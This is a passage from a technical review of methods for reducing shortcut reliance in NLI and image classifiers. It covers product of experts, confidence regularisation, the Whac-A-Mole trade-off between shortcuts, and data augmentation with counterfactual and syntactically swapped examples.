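The jointly trained models kept most of the gain on each test and lost almost no accuracy on ordinary MNLI, so it is possible to correct two biases in one model. The tests cover only the two biases that the training targeted, so it is unclear whether others became worse. The experiment also did not include a length model, which had lowered IS-SD in Liu and colleagues' experiments even when used alone.

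### Did the combinations count the same clue twice?

The results may be poor because the bias-only models detect some of the same features. A hypothesis made by deleting words from the premise is short and shares all its words with the premise, so the length model and the overlap model may both respond to it. The hypothesis-only model can also detect the hypothesis's length.

Suppose two bias-only models react to the same clue, and each gives entailment 0.8 and the other labels 0.1. Their product is

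0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.64 / 0.66 ≈ 0.97

If the clue is right 80% of the time, the correct probability is still 0.8, because the second model adds no information. To bring the combined prediction down from 0.97 to 0.8, the main model would have to give entailment a probability of about 0.06, instead of the one third it would give if it ignored the clue. The main model would therefore learn to answer against the clue, as happened in the artificial dataset with the "0" and "1" tokens.

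Multiplying weights has a similar effect. Take 100 training examples with a clue that suggests the right label in 80 and a wrong one in 20. Suppose again that each bias-only model gives the suggested label 0.8 and the others 0.1. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth is

effective size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

| Identical bias-only models | Weight of each easy example | Weight of each counterexample | Counterexamples' share of the total weight | Effective size |
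|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 100 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 53% | 60 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 84% | 28 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.729 | 96% | 22 |

With three identical bias-only models, the main model learns almost entirely from the 20 counterexamples, in which the suggested label is always wrong.

Real bias-only models differ from one another, so the effect on MNLI must be smaller. Utama and colleagues found that an overlap model gave a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI's examples. Accuracy on MNLI with the multiplied weights was 84.0%, compared with 83.5% for the baseline, which would be unlikely if the training set had shrunk to a fraction of its size.

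The summed log-probabilities fit the explanation better, since they lowered MNLI accuracy to 81.2%. But product of experts against length alone lowered it to 80.9%, so the length model may have caused most of the drop. A combination of only the overlap and hypothesis models would help settle this, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

The jointly trained models of Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors provide a partial test of whether double counting does harm. Their version of focal loss averages the bias-only models' predictions, so if two models both assign a probability of 0.8, the result is still 0.8 and nothing is counted twice. It did about as well as the joint product of experts, so double counting seems to have done little harm with those two bias-only models, which use mostly different information.

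The IS-SD score of 54.6% does not show which way the model was wrong. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and so does one that has learned to reject every pair with high overlap. Separate scores for the two labels would show whether the model still relied on overlap or had over-corrected.

### Would three ordinary models have done as well?

An ensemble often does better than its members because they make different mistakes and the majority corrects some of them. On LI-TS, the three debiased models scored 81.8%, 82.0% and 81.3%, and the ensemble scored 84.5%. On IS-SD, they scored 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%, and the ensemble scored 72.5%. The ensemble beat its best member on both tests, so at least some of its advantage comes from combining models.

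Liu and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with three ordinary BERT-base models that differ only in their random seeds, so we can't tell how much the debiasing contributed. They also combined three ordinary RoBERTa-large models, trained on a larger mixture of datasets, and that ensemble scored 77.5% on IS-SD, compared with 79.6% for a single model. This suggests that ensembling alone does not reliably improve IS-SD scores, and that debiasing may have mattered for BERT. But the models and training data were different, and the 2.1-point gap is small for such an unstable test.

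The ensemble also needs three times as much computation for every answer, and it did not improve every score. Its PI-SP score was the same as the baseline's, and its IS-CS score was half a point lower.

### Keeping in-distribution accuracy

Clark and his co-authors acknowledged that their methods effectively reduce the amount of training data, because the main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already solves. This does the most harm to weak models. When Karimi Mahabadi and her co-authors applied focal loss to InferSent on SNLI, accuracy on the hard items rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, but accuracy on the whole test set fell from 84.2% to 73.5%.

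Some of this sacrifice may be unnecessary. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared biased models with main models on MNLI and a fact-checking dataset. In about a third to a half of cases, the biased model's behaviour did not predict the main model's, and the two based their decisions on very different parts of the input. So when a biased model can solve an example from a clue, the main model does not always solve it the same way.

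Utama and colleagues proposed confidence regularisation, which keeps every example but makes the main model less certain about the easy ones. They first train an ordinary BERT, the teacher, and record the probability tⱼ that it gives to each label j. They then adjust these probabilities with b, the bias-only model's probability for the correct label:

sⱼ = tⱼ^(1 − b) / Σ tₖ^(1 − b), where the sum runs over all three labels k

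A second BERT learns to reproduce the adjusted probabilities instead of the original labels. If b is 0, the teacher's probabilities stay the same, and as b approaches 1, the probability of each of the three labels approaches one third.

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 and the others 0.04 and 0.01. For an easy example with b = 0.9, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. For a counterexample with b = 0.05, they are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. The correct label is still the most probable in both cases, so the model is trained to answer the easy example correctly, but with low confidence.

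The table compares this with product of experts. Each debiased model has a score only for the bias it was trained against.

| BERT-base model | MNLI matched test set (%) | HANS (%) | Hard items of the matched test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 84.6 | 61.1 | 76.8 |
| Product of experts, overlap | 83.0 | 69.2 | – |
| Confidence regularisation, overlap | 84.7 | 69.1 | – |
| Product of experts, hypothesis | 82.8 | – | 79.8 |
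| Confidence regularisation, hypothesis | 84.1 | – | 78.3 |

When used to reduce overlap bias, confidence regularisation improved performance on HANS as much as product of experts did, but without the loss on MNLI. When used to reduce reliance on clues in the hypothesis, it lost less accuracy than product of experts but gained only half as much on the hard items.

Some of the improvement occurs without the bias-only model. A second BERT trained on the teacher's unadjusted probabilities scored 64.4% on HANS, 3.3 points above the baseline.

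Confidence regularisation is less effective when a bias is very strong. A word-overlap model can correctly classify almost 80% of a dataset of Quora question pairs labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. On a test set of non-duplicates that share most of their words, ordinary BERT scored 9.8%, confidence regularisation 19.8% and product of experts 49.9%. On the duplicates in the same test set, BERT scored 96.9%, confidence regularisation 91.0% and product of experts 71.0%.

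Utama and colleagues warned that models trained with product of experts might "become biased in some other ways". They tested each model only on the bias it targeted, so their results do not rule this out for confidence regularisation. They left correcting several biases at once to future work.

### The clue remains in the model

A model can score higher on HANS and still detect word overlap. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal representations of ordinary and debiased BERT models to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. To measure how much the representations help, they used a compression score, which is the number of bits needed to record the answers by guessing, divided by the number needed with the probe.

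The score was 1.9 for BERT before any training on NLI, 3.2 after ordinary training on MNLI, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. The debiased models nevertheless got 53% to 75% of HANS's non-entailment items for lexical overlap correct, compared with 39% before debiasing. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the focal loss, overlap became even easier to detect.

Two of the debiasing methods were exceptions to this pattern on SNLI, where they made overlap harder to detect and still improved HANS scores. The pattern is not necessarily a defect, since a debiased model may need to detect overlap to handle such pairs more cautiously. But it does mean that these methods change how a model uses a clue more than whether the clue is available.

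## Why can removing one bias make another do more harm?

When Liu and colleagues trained BERT against one bias, its scores on tests for other biases often fell. Computer vision researchers have studied this effect more directly, because they can add clues to an image and control how often each clue matches the label.

### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures for telling "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. Each picture has two clues unrelated to the car itself: the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and an object beside the car (such as a stop sign or a cow). In the training set, each clue agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the two are independent once the label is known. So both clues agree with the label in 90.25%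 of the pictures, only one does in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

The table shows how an image classifier did after ordinary training and after training against one or both clues. Overall accuracy weights each group of pictures by its share of the training set.

| Training | Clue corrected | Overall (%) | Background misleads (%) | Object misleads (%) | Both mislead (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
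| Ordinary | None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Balanced subsampling | Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |
| Balanced subsampling | Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
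| Domain-independent | Both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |

Group DRO gives the most weight to the group of pictures on which the model currently does worst. Domain-independent training learns a separate classifier for each value of the clue, and balanced subsampling discards pictures until all groups are the same size. All three methods require the value of the clue to be labelled in every training picture.

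Correcting for the background made the classifiers worse on pictures with a misleading object, where accuracy fell from 86.4% to between 56.2% and 69.1%. Correcting for the object made them worse on pictures with a misleading background. Li and colleagues compared this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. But accuracy on pictures where both the object and the background were misleading rose in every case, though only slightly in one.

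Methods that have to guess the clue had the same problem. EIIL, for example, uses the mistakes of a partly trained model to find examples that go against a shortcut, much as the NLI methods use a bias-only model. After one pass through the data, the partly trained model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the validation pictures and the object in 60.6%, so EIIL mainly corrected for the background. Its accuracy was 91.3% when the background was misleading and 70.8% when the object was. After two passes, the partly trained model's answers matched each clue about 71% of the time. With that model, EIIL's accuracy was 74.0% when the background was misleading and 88.7% when the object was.

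The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, many training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test pictures raised an ordinary model's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. The increase was 36 points for a model trained to rely less on texture, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater reliance on the watermark. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the difference between the two models is three pictures.

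"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture and learns how much weight to give each layer on a new picture. Its accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.6% when the background was misleading, 94.0% when the object was, and 90.8% when both were. Similarly, on the Liu suite, three separately debiased models together did better than one model trained against all three biases.

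### When a helpful shortcut disappears

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains such results with a linear model. There are two labels, one real feature and several shortcuts. Each shortcut agrees with the label in more than half of the training examples, and all the features are independent of one another once the label is known. If a feature agrees with the label in a proportion ρ of the training examples, its strength is

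s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

A feature that is right 88% of the time has a strength of about 2, and one that is right half the time has a strength of 0. With unlimited data, logistic regression adds up exactly these strengths, which are positive for features that predict one label and negative for features that predict the other.

Alavi calls a shortcut "covered" if edits to the training examples make it random, without changing the correct labels. Its strength is then 0, while the strengths of the other features stay the same. For any group of examples in which the real feature agrees with the label, the margin is

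margin = strength of the real feature + uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − uncovered shortcuts that disagree

The model labels the group correctly if the margin is above zero.

As an example from NLI, take the premise "The nurse arrived before the pilot" and the hypothesis "The pilot arrived before the nurse, not after." The label is contradiction. High word overlap misleadingly suggests entailment, while the word *not* suggests contradiction, even though the order of the names is the real reason for the label. If the real feature has a strength of 1.5, overlap 2 and negation 1, the margins are:

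| Group | Nothing covered | Negation covered | Overlap covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clues help | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Overlap misleads, negation helps | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Negation misleads, overlap helps | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both clues mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At first, the model gets the example about the nurse and the pilot right, because the real feature and negation together outweigh overlap, with a margin of 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5. Removing the negation bias lowers the margin to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model gets the example wrong.

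The worst group's margin improves from −1.5 to −0.5 but stays negative, so the model still gets that group wrong. Accuracy alone would show one group getting worse and none getting better. Covering overlap instead makes all four margins positive.

Alavi proved three general results for this model:

- Worst-group accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts. In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut misleads, so covering one can only increase the margin.
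- Accuracy on a single group can fall. Covering a helpful shortcut of strength s lowers the group's margin by s, so the model starts to get the group wrong if its margin was above zero but no greater than s.
- Training does not always have to cover every shortcut. The model gets all groups right if the real feature is stronger than all the uncovered shortcuts combined, so the most efficient approach is to cover the strongest shortcuts first.

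The UrbanCars results fit the first two. Correcting for one clue lowered accuracy where the other misled, but raised it where both did.

### Simulations and image experiments

Alavi tested the theory against 19,200 changes in accuracy in simulations with three shortcuts. The theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of cases. Because the simulated data met all the theory's assumptions, this result mainly confirms the mathematics.

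In a harder test, on real networks, Alavi added four markers to pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each marker matched the label 95% of the time. After ordinary training, a network scored 99.2% on similar pictures but 0% when all four markers indicated the wrong label. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%.

Covering one more marker significantly changed accuracy in 72.5% of 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered marker had been helpful and a misleading one was still uncovered, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

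Covering a helpful marker lowered accuracy by 8.5 points even when all of a group's misleading markers were already covered, contrary to the prediction that it would make no difference. Alavi attributes the drop to pictures in which the network misjudged the animal but had still reached the right answer because of the helpful markers.

With eight markers, covering four did not make the network less reliant on the other four. On pictures where only the uncovered markers were misleading, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

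The effect was smaller with photographs of birds, where the shortcuts were the background and a watermark. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

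### How well does the theory fit NLI?

The theory's most doubtful assumption for NLI is that biases are independent. Hypotheses made by deleting words from the premise, for example, tend to be short and to overlap heavily with it. One word can also carry several clues. Adding *not* to a hypothesis adds a negation, makes the hypothesis longer and usually reduces overlap. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, suggests that having several clues in one word may limit the method, because it works on individual words or pixels.

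NLI also usually has three labels, so a clue may help rule out one wrong label but not the other. Negation, for example, might help a model choose contradiction over entailment but do little to separate contradiction from neutral.

Product of experts has the same aim as covering a shortcut if its independence assumption holds, but reweighting does not generally make a clue random. When Alavi edited only half of the simulated training examples, the covered shortcuts kept some influence, and 35% of the predicted falls occurred, compared with 98.4% when every example was edited. Partial debiasing may therefore do less harm to other groups, but it leaves more of the original bias.

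Alavi ran one experiment on NLI, with BERT-base trained on MNLI and tested on HANS. A program searched 12 ways of rewriting the training examples for the ones that changed BERT's answers most. In all three runs, the first one it selected made hypotheses wordier. Training on these rewrites lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, which Alavi describes as a Whac-A-Mole step. The score rose to 62.3% as the program added more kinds of rewriting.

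This is weak evidence for the theory, because the drop is only twice the standard deviation of the ordinary model's score across seeds, and the wordier hypotheses were among the rewrites most likely to have wrong labels.

Reweighting against length lowered the HANS score on the Liu suite too, by 6.9 points. Losing a helpful clue does not easily explain this drop. HANS hypotheses are short, and in SNLI short hypotheses suggest entailment. If this also holds in MNLI, removing the length clue should make the model worse on the entailment half of HANS and better on the other half.

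If accuracy on the second half did not change, accuracy on the entailment items would have to fall by 13.8 points to lower the total that much. That would be surprising, because BERT normally gets almost all of them right. Stronger reliance on overlap would explain the drop more naturally, but Liu and colleagues report only the total. The length clue in MNLI is also weak and may work differently.

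### Lost support or greater reliance?

Removing negation could therefore make overlap do more harm in two ways. The model may rely on overlap as much as before but no longer have negation to counteract it (lost support), or training without negation may lead the model to rely more on overlap (greater reliance).

In Alavi's logistic model, only lost support occurs, because the other strengths do not change. In a second version of the theory, for training data in which the real feature and the shortcuts left uncovered are always right, reliance on another shortcut can appear to grow. In one example, covering the first of three shortcuts raised the second's normalised weight from 0.467 to 0.548. But the real feature's weight rose by the same factor, from 0.583 to 0.685, so the balance between them stayed the same.

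Losing the background's help may also be enough to explain some of the UrbanCars results. On pictures with a misleading object, the classifier trained with balanced subsampling against the background scored 56.2% when the background helped and 56.8% when it misled, so it was evidently ignoring the background. The ordinary classifier scored 86.4% and 28.4% on the same two groups, which averages 57.4%. A classifier that stopped using the background but relied on the object as much as before could plausibly score close to that average on both groups. The fall from 86.4% to 56.2% therefore does not show that the classifier relied more on the object.

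Removing one bias is more likely to make a model rely more on another when the two are correlated. Suppose overlap and length always point to the same label in the training data, and an ordinary model gives each a strength of 1 and a real feature a strength of 1.5. If overlap points to the wrong label in an example but length and the real feature point to the right one, the margin is 1.5 − 1 + 1 = 1.5.

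If training then makes length random, the model has to get all the information that the two clues shared from overlap, so overlap's strength rises to 2. The margin falls to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Half of the fall comes from losing length as a clue, and half from relying more on overlap.

### Penalties that shift weight onto a shortcut

Regularisation provides a concrete case of greater reliance. It adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, where a weight is the number by which a linear model multiplies a feature:

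loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares. Both are used in the hope of removing shortcuts. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines what happens when a model has no way to distinguish shortcuts from its other features in advance.

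L1 regularisation favours models that use few features. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two real features, and a shortcut happens to equal that sum in the training data. The real features need two weights of 1, for a penalty of 2, but the shortcut needs only one, for a penalty of 1, so L1 favours the shortcut. L1 also moved the weight onto the shortcut in a simulation by Hong and colleagues, where the shortcut was correlated with two unidentified real features.

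Hong and colleagues also state that L2 never increases a shortcut's weight, but this is not true in general, and their own simulation showed L2 increasing the model's dependence on the shortcut. Take a real feature with a true weight of 1 and a shortcut with a true weight of 0, both with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. With enough data, an unpenalised model finds the correct weights. With λ = 0.1, L2 gives

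real feature: (1.1 − 0.8²) / (1.1² − 0.8²) ≈ 0.81

shortcut: (0.1 × 0.8) / (1.1² − 0.8²) ≈ 0.14

L2 regularization tends to spread weight over correlated features, so some weight moves from the real feature to the shortcut. Hong and colleagues prove that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, but this does not guarantee that each individual weight shrinks.

In that simulation, only causal effect regularisation worked. It penalises features more heavily the smaller their estimated effect on the outcome. But Hong and colleagues set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's effect to 1, so the method was given the information it needed to find the shortcut.

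They also tested regularisation on a two-label version of MNLI in which negation words appeared in contradictions in the training set but in entailments in the test set. Penalties with λ above 0.01 reduced the weight on negation but also made predictions less accurate. The experiment had only one deliberate shortcut, so it does not show whether weight moved to overlap or length. These penalties also differ from the reweighting and product of experts that Liu and colleagues used. The regularisation experiments show that weight can move to a correlated shortcut, but not that this happened on the suite.

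### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

Few studies measure how shortcuts affect one another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, lists this as a subject for future research. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts, so a model that passes may have switched to unknown ones.

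Existing predictions on the Liu suite could provide a first check. If BERT's PI-SP score fell after training against overlap because the model had lost a useful cue, the new errors should mostly be on items where overlap had suggested the right label. But the score fell by only about 14 items, too few for a convincing comparison.

A better experiment would test overlap on items without negation, so the removed clue could not have provided any support. Researchers could write two versions of each hypothesis with the same meaning, one repeating the premise's words and the other using synonyms. They would then measure how much the extra overlap increases the model's log-odds for entailment (the logarithm of p / (1 − p)) before and after training against negation.

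With the strengths from the earlier example, an item with misleading overlap and no negation clue has a margin of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Under lost support, the margin stays at −0.5 after training against negation. If the model instead comes to rely more on overlap, so that overlap's strength rises to 2.5, the margin falls to −1. The model gets the item wrong in either case, so accuracy alone would not show the difference.

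Training can also make a model more or less confident in all its predictions. To account for this, the researchers would need to compare the effect of overlap with the effect of changing the real relationship between the sentences, for example by swapping the nurse and the pilot. If the effect of overlap grows relative to the effect of the swap, the model now relies more on overlap. If the ratio of the two effects stays the same but accuracy falls on items where negation used to help, the cause is that the model has lost the help that negation gave it. Both could happen at once. The experiment would also need several random seeds.

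## How much does rewriting training examples help?

Reweighting and product of experts use only the examples already in a dataset, and MNLI has few that contradict the word-overlap rule. Data augmentation adds new examples, which a program, a person or another model makes by altering existing ones.

### Four ways to double the training set

Liu and colleagues tried four automatic methods on MNLI. Each made one new example from every original, which doubled the training set to about 785,000.

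- Text swap exchanges the premise and the hypothesis. Contradictions keep their label, and an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models, trained on four NLI datasets, labelled the other swapped pairs.
- Synonym substitution replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives in the hypothesis with synonyms from WordNet. The new phrase has to resemble the old one, but any similarity above zero is enough, on a scale from −1 to 1.
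- Masked-language-model substitution hides 30% of the content words in the hypothesis. BERT-large guesses what each hidden word might be, and the program picks one of the 100 most probable guesses at random.
- Paraphrasing by back-translation uses machine translation to turn the hypothesis into German and back into English.

The last three methods keep the original label, even if the new words make it wrong. WordNet lists *gondola* as a synonym of *car*, because both words can mean the cabin of an airship, so "The man is driving a car" could become "The man is driving a gondola." If the hidden word is *asleep*, one of BERT's predictions could easily be *awake*.

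To see how often this happens, three annotators labelled 50 new examples from each method. The majority agreed with the assigned label for 84.0% of the swapped pairs, 82.0% of the synonym substitutions, 88.1% of the masked-language-model substitutions and 92.9% of the paraphrases. With so few examples, the margin of error is around ten points, so the order of the methods could be due to chance. But the predictions of the best model that Liu and colleagues had trained matched 76.9% of the labels for synonym substitutions, 83.5% for masked-language-model substitutions and 94.5% for paraphrases, which is the same order as the annotators' results for those three methods.

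An error rate of 18% would add about 71,000 wrong labels to the training set. But in Nie and colleagues' check, individual annotators disagreed with about a tenth of MNLI's labels, so the paraphrases may be no noisier than the original data.

### Swapping helps most on the swap test

The table gives the scores of BERT-base trained on MNLI alone, and the change in percentage points after each kind of augmentation.

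| Test | MNLI alone (%) | Text swap | Synonyms | Masked language model | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CD | 72.2 | −0.5 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| PI-SP | 73.9 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| IS-SD | 63.8 | −0.3 | −1.4 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| IS-CS | 65.4 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| LI-LI | 85.6 | +0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| LI-TS | 82.6 | +4.2 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| ST | 63.5 | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
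| Suite average | 72.4 | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Average of four other NLI test sets | 58.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Text swap produced the highest average, 73.6%. About half of the gain came from LI-TS, which consists of swapped MNLI pairs, the same kind of example the model was trained on. The other six scores rose by an average of only 0.6 points.

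Liu and colleagues had suggested that swapping might reduce reliance on clues in the hypothesis, but scores in both partial-input columns fell slightly. The drop on PI-SP is only about four items and could be chance.

The three-point gain on the stress tests is harder to attribute to training on similar examples. MNLI's premises tend to be longer than its hypotheses, so swapping them trains the model on longer hypotheses. That might help on the two stress tests that add a tautology to the hypothesis, but Liu and colleagues report only the combined score for all the stress tests.

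Some of the gain from swapping may also come from the RoBERTa ensemble, which labelled the swapped entailment and neutral pairs, about two thirds of the new examples. BERT-base was therefore learning from a stronger model that had been trained on three other datasets. One could test this by adding only the swapped contradictions, whose labels do not depend on the ensemble, or by having the ensemble relabel the original pairs without swapping them. Liu and colleagues report neither experiment.

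Synonym substitution lowered the average to 71.8%. Its largest loss was 2.4 points on PI-CD, or almost 80 items. Masked-language-model substitution made little difference overall (72.6%).

Paraphrasing raised the average to 73.3% and was the only method that improved scores on PI-SP. Its largest gain was 2.7 points on IS-SD, but scores on that test vary so much between training runs that the gain could be due to chance.

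### Edits that keep the label also keep the clue

These methods do little about clues in the hypothesis, partly because they can leave the conditional probability p(label | word) unchanged. Suppose *nobody* occurs in 100 hypotheses, of which 93 are contradictions. If a program adds one paraphrase of each hypothesis but keeps *nobody* and the label, the training set has 200 such hypotheses, of which 186 are contradictions, so the probability is still 0.93. Even if the paraphrase changes *nobody* to *no one*, the new phrase becomes a clue to the same label.

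Swapping has a similar limitation. It puts a copy of each *nobody* sentence in the premise position but leaves the original in the hypothesis position. The probability that a hypothesis containing *nobody* is labeled a contradiction changes only if some of the original premises also contained the word. The swapped contradictions also make *nobody* in the premise a new clue to contradiction.

An edit that changes the label, by contrast, can stop the word from predicting the label. If each of the 100 hypotheses also appears with two new premises, so that it occurs once with every label, the probability of contradiction falls from 93/100 to 100/300, or one third, the same as for the other two labels.

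*AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compared edits that preserve an example's label with edits that change it, using 20,000 SNLI examples as the original training set. The label-preserving edits, which were synonym replacement, back-translation and masked-language-model substitution, nearly always lowered accuracy on both SNLI and other test sets. Label-changing edits made by a program improved accuracy on the other test sets and did about as well as edits made by people.

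The program removes the words that most affect a classifier's answer and has a language model replace them with text that fits a different label. For example, it changed the premise "A group of men riding bicycles in a line" to "A group of men sitting in a crowded cafe", which contradicts the hypothesis "The men riding together."

### Swapping subjects and objects

Another option is to write new examples that contradict one specific shortcut. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020), the shortcut was word overlap. A program swapped the subject and object in hypotheses from MNLI, then used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis. For example, it paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair non-entailment.

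The experiment was meant to find out why BERT fails on HANS. If BERT already represents who did what to whom, but MNLI rarely requires that information, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. If BERT lacks the information, it should need many examples of each construction.

Adding 405 swapped examples, about 0.1% of the training set, raised accuracy on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap from 28% to 71%. With 1,215 examples, accuracy on these items reached 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows the average over 15 training runs with the set of 1,215.

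| HANS items | Correct label | MNLI alone (%) | With 1,215 swapped examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | Non-entailment | 28 | 73 |
| – subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 19 | 100 |
| – prepositional phrase | Non-entailment | 41 | 89 |
| – relative clause | Non-entailment | 33 | 83 |
| – passive | Non-entailment | 1 | 13 |
| Subsequence | Non-entailment | 5 | 23 |
| Constituent | Non-entailment | 13 | 18 |
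| Lexical overlap, all | Entailment | 96 | 77 |
| – passive | Entailment | 100 | 67 |
| Subsequence | Entailment | 99 | 85 |
| Constituent | Entailment | 99 | 97 |

The improvement extended to sentences with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, although none of the new examples targeted those constructions. This supports the idea that BERT already had useful information about sentence structure. ESIM had shown almost no such transfer in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

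The gains were much smaller for the subsequence and constituent rules, and accuracy fell on all three groups of entailment items, so the total HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. Part of the 45-point gain on lexical overlap may come from the model answering "non-entailment" more often in general.

BERT's results on passive sentences suggest that it also learned a new shortcut. Before augmentation, it averaged about 50% on the two kinds of passive item, because it nearly always answered "entailment". After augmentation, it averaged 40%, worse than guessing.

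A model that compared the order of the nouns would make these mistakes. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", but the nouns change places, as in the new non-entailment examples. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not entail "The senators helped the managers", but the nouns stay in the same order.

Min and colleagues suggest instead that BERT's pretraining taught it too little about passives. They also added passive sentences to the training data, but accuracy on the passive non-entailment items was only 1% with the largest set.

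Some of the new labels were wrong because the program was written as if swapping the subject and object always makes an entailment false. But if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer, so the entailment still holds. The wrong labels did not visibly lower performance on MNLI, perhaps because even the largest set of new examples was small. The experiment did not cover the other columns of the Liu suite, so the new examples' effect on a model's reliance on clues in the hypothesis is unknown.

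### Asking people to change the label

People can make edits that a simple rule cannot. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to change SNLI examples just enough to make a different label correct. Researchers call the edited examples counterfactual examples.

One premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. The hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts this. One worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which the premise entails, and another edit, "The man wears bifocals", is neutral.

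Workers edited each hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels, and did the same for each premise, producing four new examples from every original. Other workers checked the labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set had 1,666 original examples and 6,664 edited ones. Workers spent about four minutes on each edit and earned 65 cents for it.

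In the premise edits, each hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label, so no word in the hypothesis can predict the label. The hypothesis edits do not guarantee this, because workers could add new clues. A hypothesis-only network trained on the combined set scored 44.0% on SNLI's original test items, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary examples.

The table compares BERT models that received both sentences.

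| Training examples | Original test items (%) | Edited premises (%) | Edited hypotheses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 ordinary | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 ordinary and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

When tested on examples with edited premises, BERT was 20 points more accurate after training on edited examples than after training on the same number of ordinary ones. It also did better than when trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. This is good evidence that BERT learned to rely more on the premise, because when only the premise is edited, clues in the hypothesis still suggest the old label.

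On edited hypotheses, however, the gain was only 3.5 points, and training on the 500,000 ordinary examples worked better. Accuracy on the original items fell by 4.3 points. The edited test items were made by the same procedure as the edited training examples, so these results don't show whether the training helps with other kinds of data.

### Comparing edited and ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, used MNLI to test whether rewriting training examples helps. They trained RoBERTa-base on the 8,300 original and edited examples, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the 1,700 original examples alone.

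Adding the edited examples to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but the combined set did no better than an equally large set of ordinary examples. If editing an example takes about as long as writing one, as other research had found, there is no obvious reason to edit examples rather than write new ones.
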